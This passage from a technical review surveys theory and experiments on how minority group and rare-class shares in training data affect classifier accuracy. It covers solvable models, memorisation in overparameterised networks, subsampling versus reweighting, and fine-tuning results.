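When the narrow group makes up 10% of the data, its accuracy is almost 17 points higher than the wide group's. Raising its share to 50% doesn't change the gap. The wide group's accuracy rises slightly when its share falls from 90% to 50%, because its examples add more noise than the narrow-group examples that replace them. So in this model, too, accuracy on a group can fall as its share of a fixed-size dataset rises.

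The accuracies in the last two rows may partly reflect how skewed each group's labels are, not just how easy the group is to learn. With $m = 0.5$, a share $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{\Delta})$ of each group has that group's more common label, which is 94.3% for the narrow group and 76.0% for the wide one. A classifier that used only group membership would match or nearly match the accuracies in the table. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues point out that a skewed label distribution can inflate accuracy in this way, and they study the effect by changing the teachers' thresholds $b_\pm$. Shrinking the variance also skews the labels and inflates accuracy, even with those thresholds at zero. Some of the advantage of narrow groups in their maps probably comes from this, and a measure that weighted both labels equally would show less of it.

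### A gap under a single rule

The accuracies can also differ when the variances are equal and one rule fits both groups, so a perfect student exists. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found a large region at $\alpha = 0.5$ where the small group's accuracy was less than 80% of the large group's. They attribute the gap to overfitting to the larger group. It disappeared when the group-label correlation $m$ was zero and shrank as they added data.

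The student's threshold must be responsible. In this set-up, flipping the sign of every input and label turns one group into the other. For a student with its threshold fixed at zero, a flipped example is equivalent to the original, so the student would be equally accurate on both groups whatever their shares. A learned threshold breaks this symmetry. If both variances are 0.5 and $m$ is 0.5, 76% of the majority but only 24% of the minority have label −1. At $\rho = 0.1$, about 71% of all training labels are −1, so a student short of data tends to predict −1, which is usually wrong for the minority.

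### Positive transfer between groups

One response to an accuracy gap between groups is to train a separate classifier for each. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that this tends to hurt the smaller group. They tested a minority that made up 10% of the data, varying the dataset size and the similarity between the two groups' rules. When the rules were similar enough, the minority did better with a classifier trained on everyone than with one trained only on its own examples, unless the dataset was very small. They call this positive transfer. The majority also benefited at intermediate dataset sizes, but not once it had plenty of data.

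The same label-weighted sum shows how this works in an example with equal variances, no shift between the groups, a 10% minority and 2.5 training examples per dimension in total.

| | Own data only | Pooled, $q_T = 0.9$ | Pooled, $q_T = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the minority | 62.1% | 75.5% | 57.4% |
| Accuracy on the majority | 77.8% | 78.5% | 77.2% |

A classifier trained only on the minority has just 0.25 examples per dimension, too few to learn the minority's rule through the noise. Adding the majority's examples provides nine times as much data. If the two groups' rules are similar, these examples push the classifier in a slightly wrong direction, but the benefit of the extra data clearly outweighs this error. If the rules are dissimilar, the majority's examples mostly push the classifier away from the minority's rule.

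With enough data, separate classifiers eventually outperform the pooled student for both groups. With unlimited examples and $q_T = 0.9$, the pooled student levels off at 87.0% accuracy on the minority and 98.6% on the majority, while separate classifiers approach 100%. The minority's separate classifier needs about 8.5 minority examples per dimension to reach 87%. This simple student doesn't reproduce the exception for very small datasets, which Sarao Mannelli and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

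They also tried training two classifiers, one for each group, with a penalty on the distance between their weights. A penalty of zero is the same as training them separately, and a very large one is effectively the same as training one classifier on both groups. In the solvable model, an intermediate penalty narrowed the accuracy gap without lowering the larger group's accuracy, and a preliminary test on CelebA gave a similar result.

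There is less evidence that real data resemble the model. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues ran a standard image network on CelebA photographs, grouped them by whether the person was wearing lipstick, and trained a linear classifier on the network's features to detect wavy hair. The under-represented group had the higher error, as in the model. But they chose wavy hair because its curves were conveniently symmetric, and for other attributes the share at which the two groups had equal error varied widely.

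### When the wider group wins

Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, tracked the Teacher-Mixture model as it trained on one new example at a time with a squared loss. They proved that their equations become exact as the dimension grows, so their analysis doesn't depend on the replica method. The two papers' findings about spread seem to conflict, although Sarao Mannelli is an author of both.

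Jain and colleagues first removed the shift, so that both groups have the same centre and evenly split labels, and gave the groups slightly different rules. At the end of training with a small learning rate, the student was closer to the teacher of group + when

$$\rho\sqrt{\Delta_+} > (1-\rho)\sqrt{\Delta_-}$$

Examples from a group with a larger standard deviation have longer input vectors on average, so they pull the weights further towards that group's rule and give the group an advantage. If the rules have similarity 0.9, group + has variance 4 and the other group has variance 1, then with equal shares the final accuracies are 95.3% on group + and 90.4% on the other group. If group + makes up 10% of the data, its accuracy is 88.2% and the other group's is 97.4%. A 10% group would need more than 81 times the majority's variance to have the higher accuracy.

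The two results describe different situations. In the example with $m = 0.5$, a narrow group gained from having one dominant label, and wide examples added noise to a small dataset. The other result has no shift, so no label dominates, and a constant supply of new examples, so the noise hardly matters. Only the conflict between the two groups' rules remains. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues suggest collecting more data from the more variable group, whereas Jain and colleagues expect the less variable group to need the larger share. Which advice is right depends on whether the groups follow different rules and on how scarce the data are.

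The preferred group can also change during training. At first, the error falls faster on the group with the larger variance, almost regardless of the group shares, which become important only late. A large shift adds an even earlier phase that favours a large group with skewed labels. Jain and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits, using rotation detection as the task and brightness in place of variance. They made the 10% group's standard deviation five times the majority's. The model did better on this group early in training and worse later, as the inequality predicts (0.1 × 1 < 0.9 × 0.2). On CIFAR-10, training curves for different group shares nearly overlapped for most of the run, so someone who stopped training early could conclude that the minority fraction makes no difference.

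*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) solves a related model for ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Its results are therefore about squared error and can't be converted directly into accuracy. As in the Teacher-Mixture model, groups of equal size can have unequal error. Training one model on the pooled data can make the gap larger or smaller than training a separate model for each group, depending on the numbers of features, parameters and examples.

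One of their experiments resembles positive transfer. In a version of Coloured MNIST with random colours, they flipped 5% of the red training labels and 25% of the green ones. Separate networks for the two colours had clearly different test errors, while a single network for both had similar errors on each. The same rule applies to both colours, so the cleaner red labels could help with the green digits.

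### Models of rare classes

Much of the solvable theory of imbalance is about rare classes. A class has a single label, so majority and minority classes can't share a labelling rule as two groups can. Sharing a rule affects whether extra majority data helps.

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, study Gaussian classes in very high dimension, where a linear classifier can fit every training example. With two classes of equal signal strength $s$ and no threshold, the error on the minority is close to

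$$Q\left(\frac{s\,N_{\min}}{\sqrt{N_{\min} + N_{\text{maj}}}}\right)$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, and the two $N$s count the training examples. Only minority examples contribute to the numerator, but every example adds noise to the denominator. With $s = 1$ and five minority examples, the error is 5.7% when there are five majority examples and 24% when there are 45. Noise from the majority has come to dominate the minority's classifier.

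This harm is the opposite of positive transfer. In the Teacher-Mixture model, a majority example carries information about a similar rule, along with its noise, but here the class means are at right angles, so a majority example carries no information about where the minority lies. The power law of Rolf and colleagues cannot represent this kind of harm. The harm also depends on the loss. Mor and Carmon show that giving the rare class a suitably larger margin changes the argument of $Q$ to $s/\sqrt{1/N_{\min} + 1/N_{\text{maj}}}$. With 5 and 45 examples, the error is then 1.7%, so the 40 extra majority examples help instead of hurting.

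Adding an ordinary learned threshold greatly increases the error on the worst class, which goes to 100% in Mor and Carmon's infinite-dimensional limit when the classes are unequal and the loss is unadjusted. The threshold was also what separated the two mirror-image groups earlier.

It is central to *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* by Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026) as well. They start from the classifier that minimises average error for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. If $\eta$ is the ratio of majority to minority examples and $D$ is the separation of the classes, adjusted for the amount of data per dimension, the minority's error is

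$$\Phi\left(-\frac{D}{2} + \frac{\log \eta}{D}\right)$$

For $D = 2$, the minority error rate is 16% with equal classes and 54% at nine to one. It rises because moving the boundary towards the minority reduces average error. The boundary's direction is still correct, whereas in Mor and Carmon's analysis majority examples corrupt it.

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué divide imbalance into four regimes, from "normal" to "catastrophic", according to how steeply performance deteriorates. They place the catastrophic regime above $\eta = e^{D^2/2}$ and say that every input then goes to the majority class. But their own formula still gives 50% accuracy on the minority at that threshold, and their summary of the regime lists averages of 24% to 34%. They also say that the overall error rises with imbalance, but for $D = 2$ their formulas give an error that falls from 16% with equal classes to 7% at a ratio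 of nine to one.

Their experiment on genomic data supports the milder claim that minority accuracy falls. With logistic regression and similar methods, minority accuracy fell from 75–80% when the classes were equal to almost zero when the majority class was twenty times larger. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, still found some minority cases at a hundred to one. The experiment created imbalance by discarding minority examples, so it can't separate the effect of a smaller minority share from that of fewer minority examples.

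### The best training share

Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024), in *Restoring balance*, applied the replica method to two classes with different means and the same covariance. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was highest when the training classes were equal in size. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was highest when the class sizes were unequal and changed fairly little with imbalance. This again suggests that much of the harm from imbalance comes from where the threshold is placed.

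In *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection*, Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues (2025) find instead that the best share of anomalies in the training set is generally not 50%. Their model has a single Gaussian population, and the teacher's boundary cuts off one side of it as anomalies. The best share depends on how rare anomalies are in the population, how much data there is and how noisy the training is.

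The shapes of the classes help to explain the difference. Loffredo and colleagues model the classes as two clouds of the same shape, so neither is inherently more informative. In Pezzicoli and colleagues' model, the anomalies are a slice from the tail of a Gaussian. If they are 10% of the population, they lie on average 0.47 standard deviations from the boundary, against 1.48 for normal examples. Examples near the boundary reveal more about its position, so anomalies are more informative on average. Pezzicoli and colleagues also find that when the training set is strongly unequal, the student tends to learn a threshold that matches the imbalance and to learn less about the direction of the boundary.

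Neither optimum carries over directly to groups. Pezzicoli and colleagues distinguish anomaly detection from imbalance between distinct populations, and place the Teacher-Mixture model in the second category. For groups, the best share also depends on how similar the labelling rules are, and the share that equalises two accuracies may not maximise either. In the example with the narrow and wide groups, both accuracies were higher at equal shares, but the gap between them was as large as before.

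## Large models that memorise the minority

A large network can do badly on new minority examples even when it classifies every minority training example correctly. The network must be overparameterised, meaning large enough to fit every training example, including mislabelled ones. Suppose such a network classifies the Waterbirds images by their backgrounds, which works for all but 5% of the training set. It can memorise each exception by a detail found in no other image, such as a particular tangle of branches, and so reach zero training error. A new waterbird in a forest has different branches around it, so the network uses the background and classifies it as a landbird.

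A model memorises an example when it uses the example's own incidental details to fit it. Sagawa and colleagues proposed this account in their 2020 paper on overparameterisation, and most later work on the subject starts from it.

### Model size and worst-group error

Sagawa and colleagues trained models of many sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds. They reweighted the loss so that each of the four groups had the same total weight. For CelebA, they varied the width of a 10-layer image network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from the output, and trained only a logistic regression on these.

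The table gives worst-group test error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy. The last row comes from a simulation described below.

| | Best small model, reweighted | Large models, reweighted | ERM, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% | Over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | About 44% |
| Simulation | 28.5% | About 55% | Over 48% |

The CelebA network with the lowest worst-group test error was the narrowest, and it misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training images. As width grew, training error fell to zero while worst-group test error more than doubled. The best Waterbirds model by the same measure had 90 random features and a worst-group training error of 17.7%. Average test error improved with size on both datasets, so anyone choosing a model by average test error would have picked a large one.

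Under ordinary training (ERM), the worst-group error was high at every model size, so size can't be the main reason that such training fails on minority groups. Increasing the model's size instead cancelled the benefit of reweighting.

The large models had their highest test errors on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds over land, even though they had fitted every training image in those groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern under ERM, where models often reached perfect training accuracy on minority groups but did poorly on them in validation and testing. The drop was especially steep when the misleading feature was simple, such as the opacity of a watermark.

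### Counting the exceptions

To find out which properties of the data make size harmful, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training examples. Each has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either 1 or −1, and the two agree in 90% of the examples. The input consists of 100 core features with mean $y$ and variance 100, and 100 spurious features with mean $a$ and variance 1. The spurious-core information ratio compares the two variances:

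$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}} = \frac{100}{1} = 100$$

When the ratio is high, the attribute is much easier to read from the input than the label is. Large models then did very well on the majority and badly on the minority. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with pure noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so large models must have done badly on the minority because of those features.

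They suggest that training favours whichever solution memorises the fewest examples. A rough count shows how this could work. The average of the 100 core features has mean $y$ and variance 1, so its sign gives the wrong label for 15.9% of examples. The average of the spurious features has a variance of only 0.01, so its sign almost always matches the attribute. A model that relies on one of these averages has to memorise the examples whose labels that average predicts wrongly.

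| Training data | Exceptions to the spurious rule | Exceptions to the core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% majority, ratio 100 | 300 | 476 |
| 50% majority, ratio 100 | 1,500 | 476 |
| 90% majority, ratio 1 | 681 | 476 |

The spurious rule has fewer exceptions only in the first row, where both the majority share and the ratio are high. The simulations mostly match this pattern. With equal groups, large models had a lower worst-group error than every small model. With a 90% majority, increasing model size was harmful only when the ratio was at least 1. Counting exceptions would place that threshold at a ratio of about 2, but a real model can combine the two rules, so an exact match would be surprising.

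A larger majority share also raised worst-group error in small models, but a higher ratio had little effect on it.

In this simulation, the model relies on the spurious feature because it is less noisy. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a model could also rely on a spurious feature because it is simpler, even where an accurate but complicated rule based on core features exists. This seems plausible for Waterbirds, since water is easier to recognise than the shape of a gull.

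### The proof for a linear model

The proof uses a simpler model in which the difficulty of memorising can be expressed as a formula. Each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features, each with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The noise features of one example form a vector with squared length close to $\sigma^2$. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles.

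Suppose the weights include $\alpha_i$ times the noise vector of example $i$. This shifts the model's output on that example by about $\alpha_i \sigma^2$ and has almost no effect on any other training or test example. Memorising each example with a shift of size $c$ therefore needs $\alpha_i = c/\sigma^2$, which adds about $c^2/\sigma^2$ to the squared length of the weight vector.

This matters because of where logistic regression ends up when it can fit all the training data. With no penalty on large weights, its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, which is the shortest weight vector that puts every training example on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. Sagawa and colleagues compare the lengths of two kinds of solution:

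$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, $n$ is the total and the $\gamma$s are constants. A model that ignores the core feature has to memorise only the minority, whereas one that ignores the spurious feature has to memorise a constant share of all the examples, because the core feature is noisy in every group. If the minority is a small enough part of the data, the spurious solution is shorter. The full proof also covers models that use both features.

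The theorem gives a worst-group error of at least two thirds when $N$ is large enough. Without noise features, the reweighted model cannot memorise examples, and its worst-group error stays below a quarter as the dataset grows. The conditions are extreme. The minority can be at most one example in 2,001 and must contain at least 100 examples, so the training set needs more than 200,000. The proof shows that memorisation can cause this failure, but the evidence that it does so at the 5% or 10% minority fractions of ordinary benchmarks comes from the experiments.

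### Subsampling against reweighting

Reweighting has no effect on the maximum-margin classifier. On an example with margin $m$, the logistic loss falls roughly as $e^{-sm}$, where $s$ is the scale of the model's weights. Multiplying that loss by $k$ is the same as reducing $sm$ by $\log k$. In CelebA, reweighting multiplies the loss on a blond man by about 52 relative to the loss on a woman who is not blond, and $\log 52$ is just under 4. Once a model fits every example, further training keeps raising $s$, so this fixed reduction eventually makes no difference.

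Subsampling changes the data, so it changes which solution is shortest. In the simulation, cutting each of the four groups to 150 examples leaves all 300 exceptions to the spurious rule but reduces the exceptions to the core rule from 476 to about 95, so the core rule now gives a much shorter solution.

Subsampling reversed the effect of size, so that larger models had lower error both on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, a large network trained on just 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best small network with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Both are far above the 4.6% that ERM reached with the full dataset, so the minority's improvement came with considerably more errors on the other groups.

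A strong penalty on large weights also lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models on all three datasets, although a small model remained the best on CelebA and in the simulation. The penalty keeps $s$ from growing and prevents the model from fitting every example, so the group weights still affect what it learns. ERM's worst-group error stayed high even with the penalty.

### The value of more majority data

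A second argument for subsampling does not involve memorisation. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask how well any method could do with a given number of minority examples. They score each method by how far its error exceeds the lowest possible error on the hardest problem in a family, with test data split equally between the groups. The minimax excess risk is the best score that any method can achieve.

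They begin with rare classes. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the density of each class changes gradually along that range. The excess risk is then at least

$$\frac{1}{600\, n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of majority examples. To classify an input, a method has to judge which class is more common at that point, which depends on the densities of both classes. Unlimited majority data would determine the majority density exactly but leave the minority density as uncertain as before. Because of the cube root, halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples.

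A simple method achieves the same rate. It subsamples the majority, divides the range into about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ bins and predicts the more common label in each bin. More elaborate methods can improve on it only by a constant factor, unless they use more information about the problem.

For two groups that share a labelling rule, the value of majority data depends on how much the groups' inputs overlap. With $\tau$ for the overlap, which is 0 for groups that never share an input and 1 for identical distributions, the bound is

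$$\frac{1}{200\,\big[(2-\tau)\, n_{\min} + \tau\, n_{\text{maj}}\big]^{1/3}}$$

With 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, the quantity in square brackets is 200 at zero overlap, 299 at 1% and 5,150 at 50%. Majority examples therefore go from nearly useless to very useful as the groups become more alike.

In the positive transfer example from the Teacher-Mixture model, the two groups had identical input distributions, so it is unsurprising that majority data helped. A linear rule can also carry over to inputs that the majority never covers, whereas the gradual rules in this theorem can differ completely from one end of the range to the other. The theorem covers the worst case, and a real minority may be closer to the linear case.

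Chatterji and colleagues tested the idea on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, starting with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, a fifth of which they set aside for validation. They trained convolutional networks with two reweighted losses and measured accuracy on equal numbers of cats and dogs. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about six points, while adding only cats gave little or no gain and sometimes lowered it. Adding five cats for every dog was less than two points better than adding the dogs alone. The experiment tested rare classes, where majority data has no value under the theory, so it doesn't show what happens with overlapping groups.

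They also collected published results for subsampling and for the best competing method on each benchmark. Worst-group accuracy with subsampling was 89.1% on Waterbirds, against 87.6% for the competing method, and 85.6% on CelebA, against 86.9%. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, subsampling reached 68.9% against 78.0%, so the discarded examples were clearly useful there.

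### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Most classifiers now start from a network already trained on a large general dataset. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned such networks until they converged. They balanced the classes instead of the groups, since group labels are often missing. They compared three ways to balance the classes: removing examples of the common class, drawing the rare class more often (upsampling) and giving the rare class more weight in the loss.

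On CelebA and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, upsampling and weighting improved worst-group accuracy at first, but later in training it collapsed to about the level of a model trained without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the rare class, whose few examples the network trains on repeatedly. Early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse.

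Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, repeated the comparison with balanced groups and found the same collapse on both datasets. Reweighting therefore also failed in models other than the wide 10-layer networks and random-feature models of the 2020 experiments.

Removing data didn't always help either. In CelebA, equalising the two hair colours keeps every blond man and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, landbirds are the common class, so equalising the classes cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, which lowered worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, it worked better to remove part of the common class and then upsample the rarer class until the two were equal.

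The results on size are harder to reconcile with the earlier work. With a suitable balancing method, larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. In Zhang's results on Waterbirds, it rose from 69.2% to 81.1% as the network grew from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters. The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA continued well after the models could fit every training example, the range in which Sagawa and colleagues had found that larger models did harm. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse.

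LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the spurious-core information ratio may be more favourable in their setting, but leave the question open. Pretraining could well have that effect, because a network that already recognises birds has a less noisy core feature. But the benefit also depended on the architecture, so pretraining isn't the whole explanation. In an older family of networks, balancing raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but increasing model size didn't raise it further.

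In a follow-up, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, several of the same researchers tested the linear theory more directly (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). They froze a trained network, reset its final layer and retrained that layer on held-out data, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, as in the proof. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the layer had not reached the maximum-margin classifier. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

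So group weights stop mattering only long after normal training would have ended. This helps to reconcile the conflicting reports about reweighting. It can help a large network if training stops early enough, but the benefit can disappear if training continues for much longer.

Group balance did matter in the follow-up. Hill and colleagues varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of that of the majority groups, while holding the amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data, and reduced it when they were less balanced. Since the rest of the network stayed frozen, it must already have contained usable core features. Much of the failure in these networks lay in how the last layer combined the features, and a fairly small balanced dataset could correct it.

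### Memorisation during training

If a network learns a majority rule first and its exceptions later, the minority's loss should stay high early in training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove this for a simplified network. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share and let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the spurious and core features. If

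$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

then there is an initial period in which the expected loss is below $\log 2$ on every majority example and above it on every minority example. A model that gave both classes equal probability would have a loss of exactly $\log 2$, so in this period the minority does worse than under random guessing. The condition combines the same two properties as the 2020 simulations. With a 95% majority, the factor $2\alpha - 1$ is 0.9. With equal groups it is zero, and no spurious feature is strong enough to satisfy the condition.

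Fazla and Hashemi chose a small training set without using group labels, relying on differences in how quickly networks learn the two kinds of feature. With ordinary training, the 10% of Waterbirds they selected gave a worst-group accuracy 11.33% higher than the full set did. Like subsampling, their method helps the minority by removing data, but it also selects informative examples, so balance may not explain all of the gain.

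In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tracked each class's loss as networks trained on 30 tables of data, each with a rare class. In most cases, the rare class's loss rose at first and its training accuracy fell to zero, while accuracy on the common class passed 99% within three epochs (passes through the data). The networks later fitted the rare class too, but generally did much worse on new examples of it.

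One exception was a dataset with about a hundred common examples for every rare one. Its classes were so well separated that the network learned both at the same rate and did well on new examples. Another was even more unbalanced but had nearly 1,300 rare examples, and the network did not neglect them early in training. So a low minority fraction did the most harm when the classes overlapped and there were few rare examples in total. The minorities here are rare classes in mostly small tables, and none of the tables has a known spurious feature, so Mustapha and colleagues provide evidence about the order in which networks learn common and rare examples rather than about misleading cues such as backgrounds.

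### Searching for memorised examples

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorisation inside a 50-layer network trained on Waterbirds. The study zeroed up to three of the network's channels, choosing those with the largest weights or gradients. Training accuracy changed by as much as 12 points on a minority group but by at most about 2 points on the majority groups. In one test with three channels removed, training accuracy on waterbirds over land changed by 10.7 points and test accuracy by only 0.3. The paper concludes that a few neurons store the minority examples.

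That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so 10.7 points is six images. For landbirds on water, removing channels changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy. Before any channels were removed, the network had fitted only 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, so it was far from having memorised the minority. Images that a network barely gets right are the easiest to disturb, and that alone would make minority images more sensitive than majority images.

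The group also fine-tuned the network to agree with a copy of itself that lacked the critical channels, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.0% to 80.9%. But they note that this procedure implicitly emphasises difficult examples. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a form of reweighting.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) used the supposed fragility of memorised examples to find minority images without group labels. Kumar trained a network to convergence on Waterbirds, then blurred each training image and recorded whether the predicted class changed.

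| Group | Training images | Predictions changed by blur |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |

The blur picked out 462 images, 169 of them from the minority groups. Kumar then trained a new network that drew equally often, within each class, from the images picked out and the rest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Balancing the true groups in the same way gave 85.8%, so the 293 majority images picked out by mistake evidently did limited damage. These results come from a single training run on one dataset.

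The method can work even if its explanation is wrong. A heavy blur destroys the fine detail of a bird but leaves the colour and layout of the background. Even a network that had learned to recognise gulls could switch its prediction for a gull in a forest to "landbird" after the blur. The changed predictions show that the network needed fine detail to classify minority images, but that detail could be in the bird as easily as in the branches. Blurring correctly classified minority images from outside the training set would help to distinguish recognition from memorisation, because the network can't have memorised those images.

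## Experiments that vary the minority fraction in images

Most experiments on memorisation keep a benchmark's group shares as they are and vary the network or the training method. Several teams have measured the effect of the share itself by training the same network on datasets of equal size that differ only in how many images come from each group. Accuracy on the minority usually rose with its share or barely changed. The CelebA test by Li and colleagues is the main exception, and their explanation for it is doubtful.

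### The share that minimises average error

Rolf and colleagues built their experiments around the error law introduced earlier, $\sigma_g^2 n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2 n^{-q} + \delta_g$. One of their examples contains all three terms. Suppose that a linear model predicts a number from $d$ inputs, with the same slopes for two groups but a separate constant for each. If the outcomes contain random noise of variance $s^2$, the expected squared error of least squares on group $g$ is about

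$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n_g} + O\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)\right)$$

The error has a $1/n_g$ term because only the group's own examples help to estimate its constant. Examples from both groups help to estimate the slopes, so that part of the error shrinks as the total $n$ grows. The leading $s^2$ is the floor $\delta_g$, which comes from noise in the outcomes and doesn't shrink with more data.

Error floors can differ between groups. If bad photographs keep the minority's error from falling below 8% and the majority's from falling below 3%, five percentage points of the gap will remain at any share and any dataset size. The other two terms can be zero. Training a separate classifier for each group makes $\tau_g$ zero, because the other group's data isn't used. If group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model handles it correctly, $\sigma_g$ is zero, and a group does equally well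 whatever its share.

Now fix the total $n$, and let $\gamma_g$ be the group's prevalence, meaning its share of the population that the classifier will serve. The training shares $\alpha_g$ affect the average error only through the first term, so the best shares minimise

$$\sum_g \gamma_g\, \sigma_g^2\, (\alpha_g n)^{-p}$$

At the minimum, moving a little data from one group to another leaves the average unchanged. That requires $\gamma_g \sigma_g^2 \alpha_g^{-(p+1)}$ to be equal for all groups, which gives

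$$\alpha_g \propto (\gamma_g\, \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$$

With $p = 1$ and equal $\sigma$, average error is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to the square root of its prevalence. For a 10% minority and a 90% majority, the square roots are in the ratio 1 to 3, so the best minority share is 25%. The table gives the error from the first term in units of $\sigma^2/n$.

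| Minority's share of training data | Minority | Majority | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Matching the population therefore does not minimize even the average error. Equal shares give the same average error as a 10% minority share, with a fifth of the error on the minority. The best share also depends on how hard each group is to learn. If the minority's $\sigma^2$ were a ninth of the majority's, its best share would be 10%, the same as its share of the population.

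### Objects and skin lesions

Rolf and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 18-layer network on two image collections. One training set had 10,000 CIFAR images, divided into animals and vehicles. The other had 4,092 photographs of skin lesions, divided into patients aged 55 or over and younger patients, and the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. The researchers tried 25 mixes of the two groups, ranging from all one group to all the other, and repeated each ten times.

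In the experiment on CIFAR images, the assumed population was 10% animals. Average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. For the lesion images, it rose sharply when less than 20% of the training set came from older patients. At other fractions the average error hardly changed, although the error on each group could change considerably.

Under the law, the average error should change little with the mix. With the values that Rolf and colleagues fitted for CIFAR, the average error is lowest when the share of animals is just over a quarter, and it is only about a tenth higher at 10% or 50%. The animals' own error roughly halves between 10% and 50%, so the average error alone is a poor guide to how much the mix matters.

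The fitted values are unreliable. Rolf and colleagues used 1,240 training runs for each dataset, but for the CIFAR animals they still got a $\tau$ of about 0.000000005 with a standard deviation of 1.8 million. The fitted exponent $q$ had reached its upper limit of 2, where $n^{-q}$ is so small that a wide range of values for $\tau$ gives nearly the same curve. The estimates also changed when they changed the smallest group size they included.

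For the skin lesions, the exponent $p$ was 0.20 for older patients and 0.13 for younger ones. Halving the first term therefore takes 32 times as many images from older patients and about 200 times as many from younger ones. A decline this slow is hard to distinguish from a floor with a few thousand images. The fit put both floors at practically zero, which seems unlikely because it would mean that a classifier trained on enough images could rank every malignant lesion above every benign one.

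These uncertainties matter for planning a dataset. In a test on book reviews, Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to a pilot sample of 5,000 reviews and used it to compute which mix of genres in a set of 40,000 would give the lowest error on the worse-off genre. When they repeated this with ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues had the same problem in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* when they fitted the law to chest X-rays. Their estimate of $\tau$ for women was about 3,137, with a standard deviation of 13,746. They suggest that the law fits well only when every group clearly improves with a larger share. Sex made no visible difference on their X-rays, so there was no trend to fit, and they used straight lines instead.

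### Rare classes and the expected test mix

In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) varied the ratio of the rarest class to the most common one separately in the training and test sets, keeping the size of the training set fixed. On CIFAR-100 and a similar collection, CINIC-10, test error was lowest when the training ratio was close to the test ratio. When the test set was imbalanced, a training set with the same imbalance gave a lower test error than a balanced one. The square-root rule, by contrast, favours a training set that is more balanced than the population.

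This is probably because a classifier learns how common each class is and uses this when an image is ambiguous. Suppose the rarer of two classes makes up 10% of the test set and 30% of the images of a certain ambiguous kind. Training on equal numbers of the two classes multiplies the odds of the rare class by nine, so a well-trained network would give these images a 79% probability of belonging to it. The network would assign them all to the rare class and be wrong about 70% of them.

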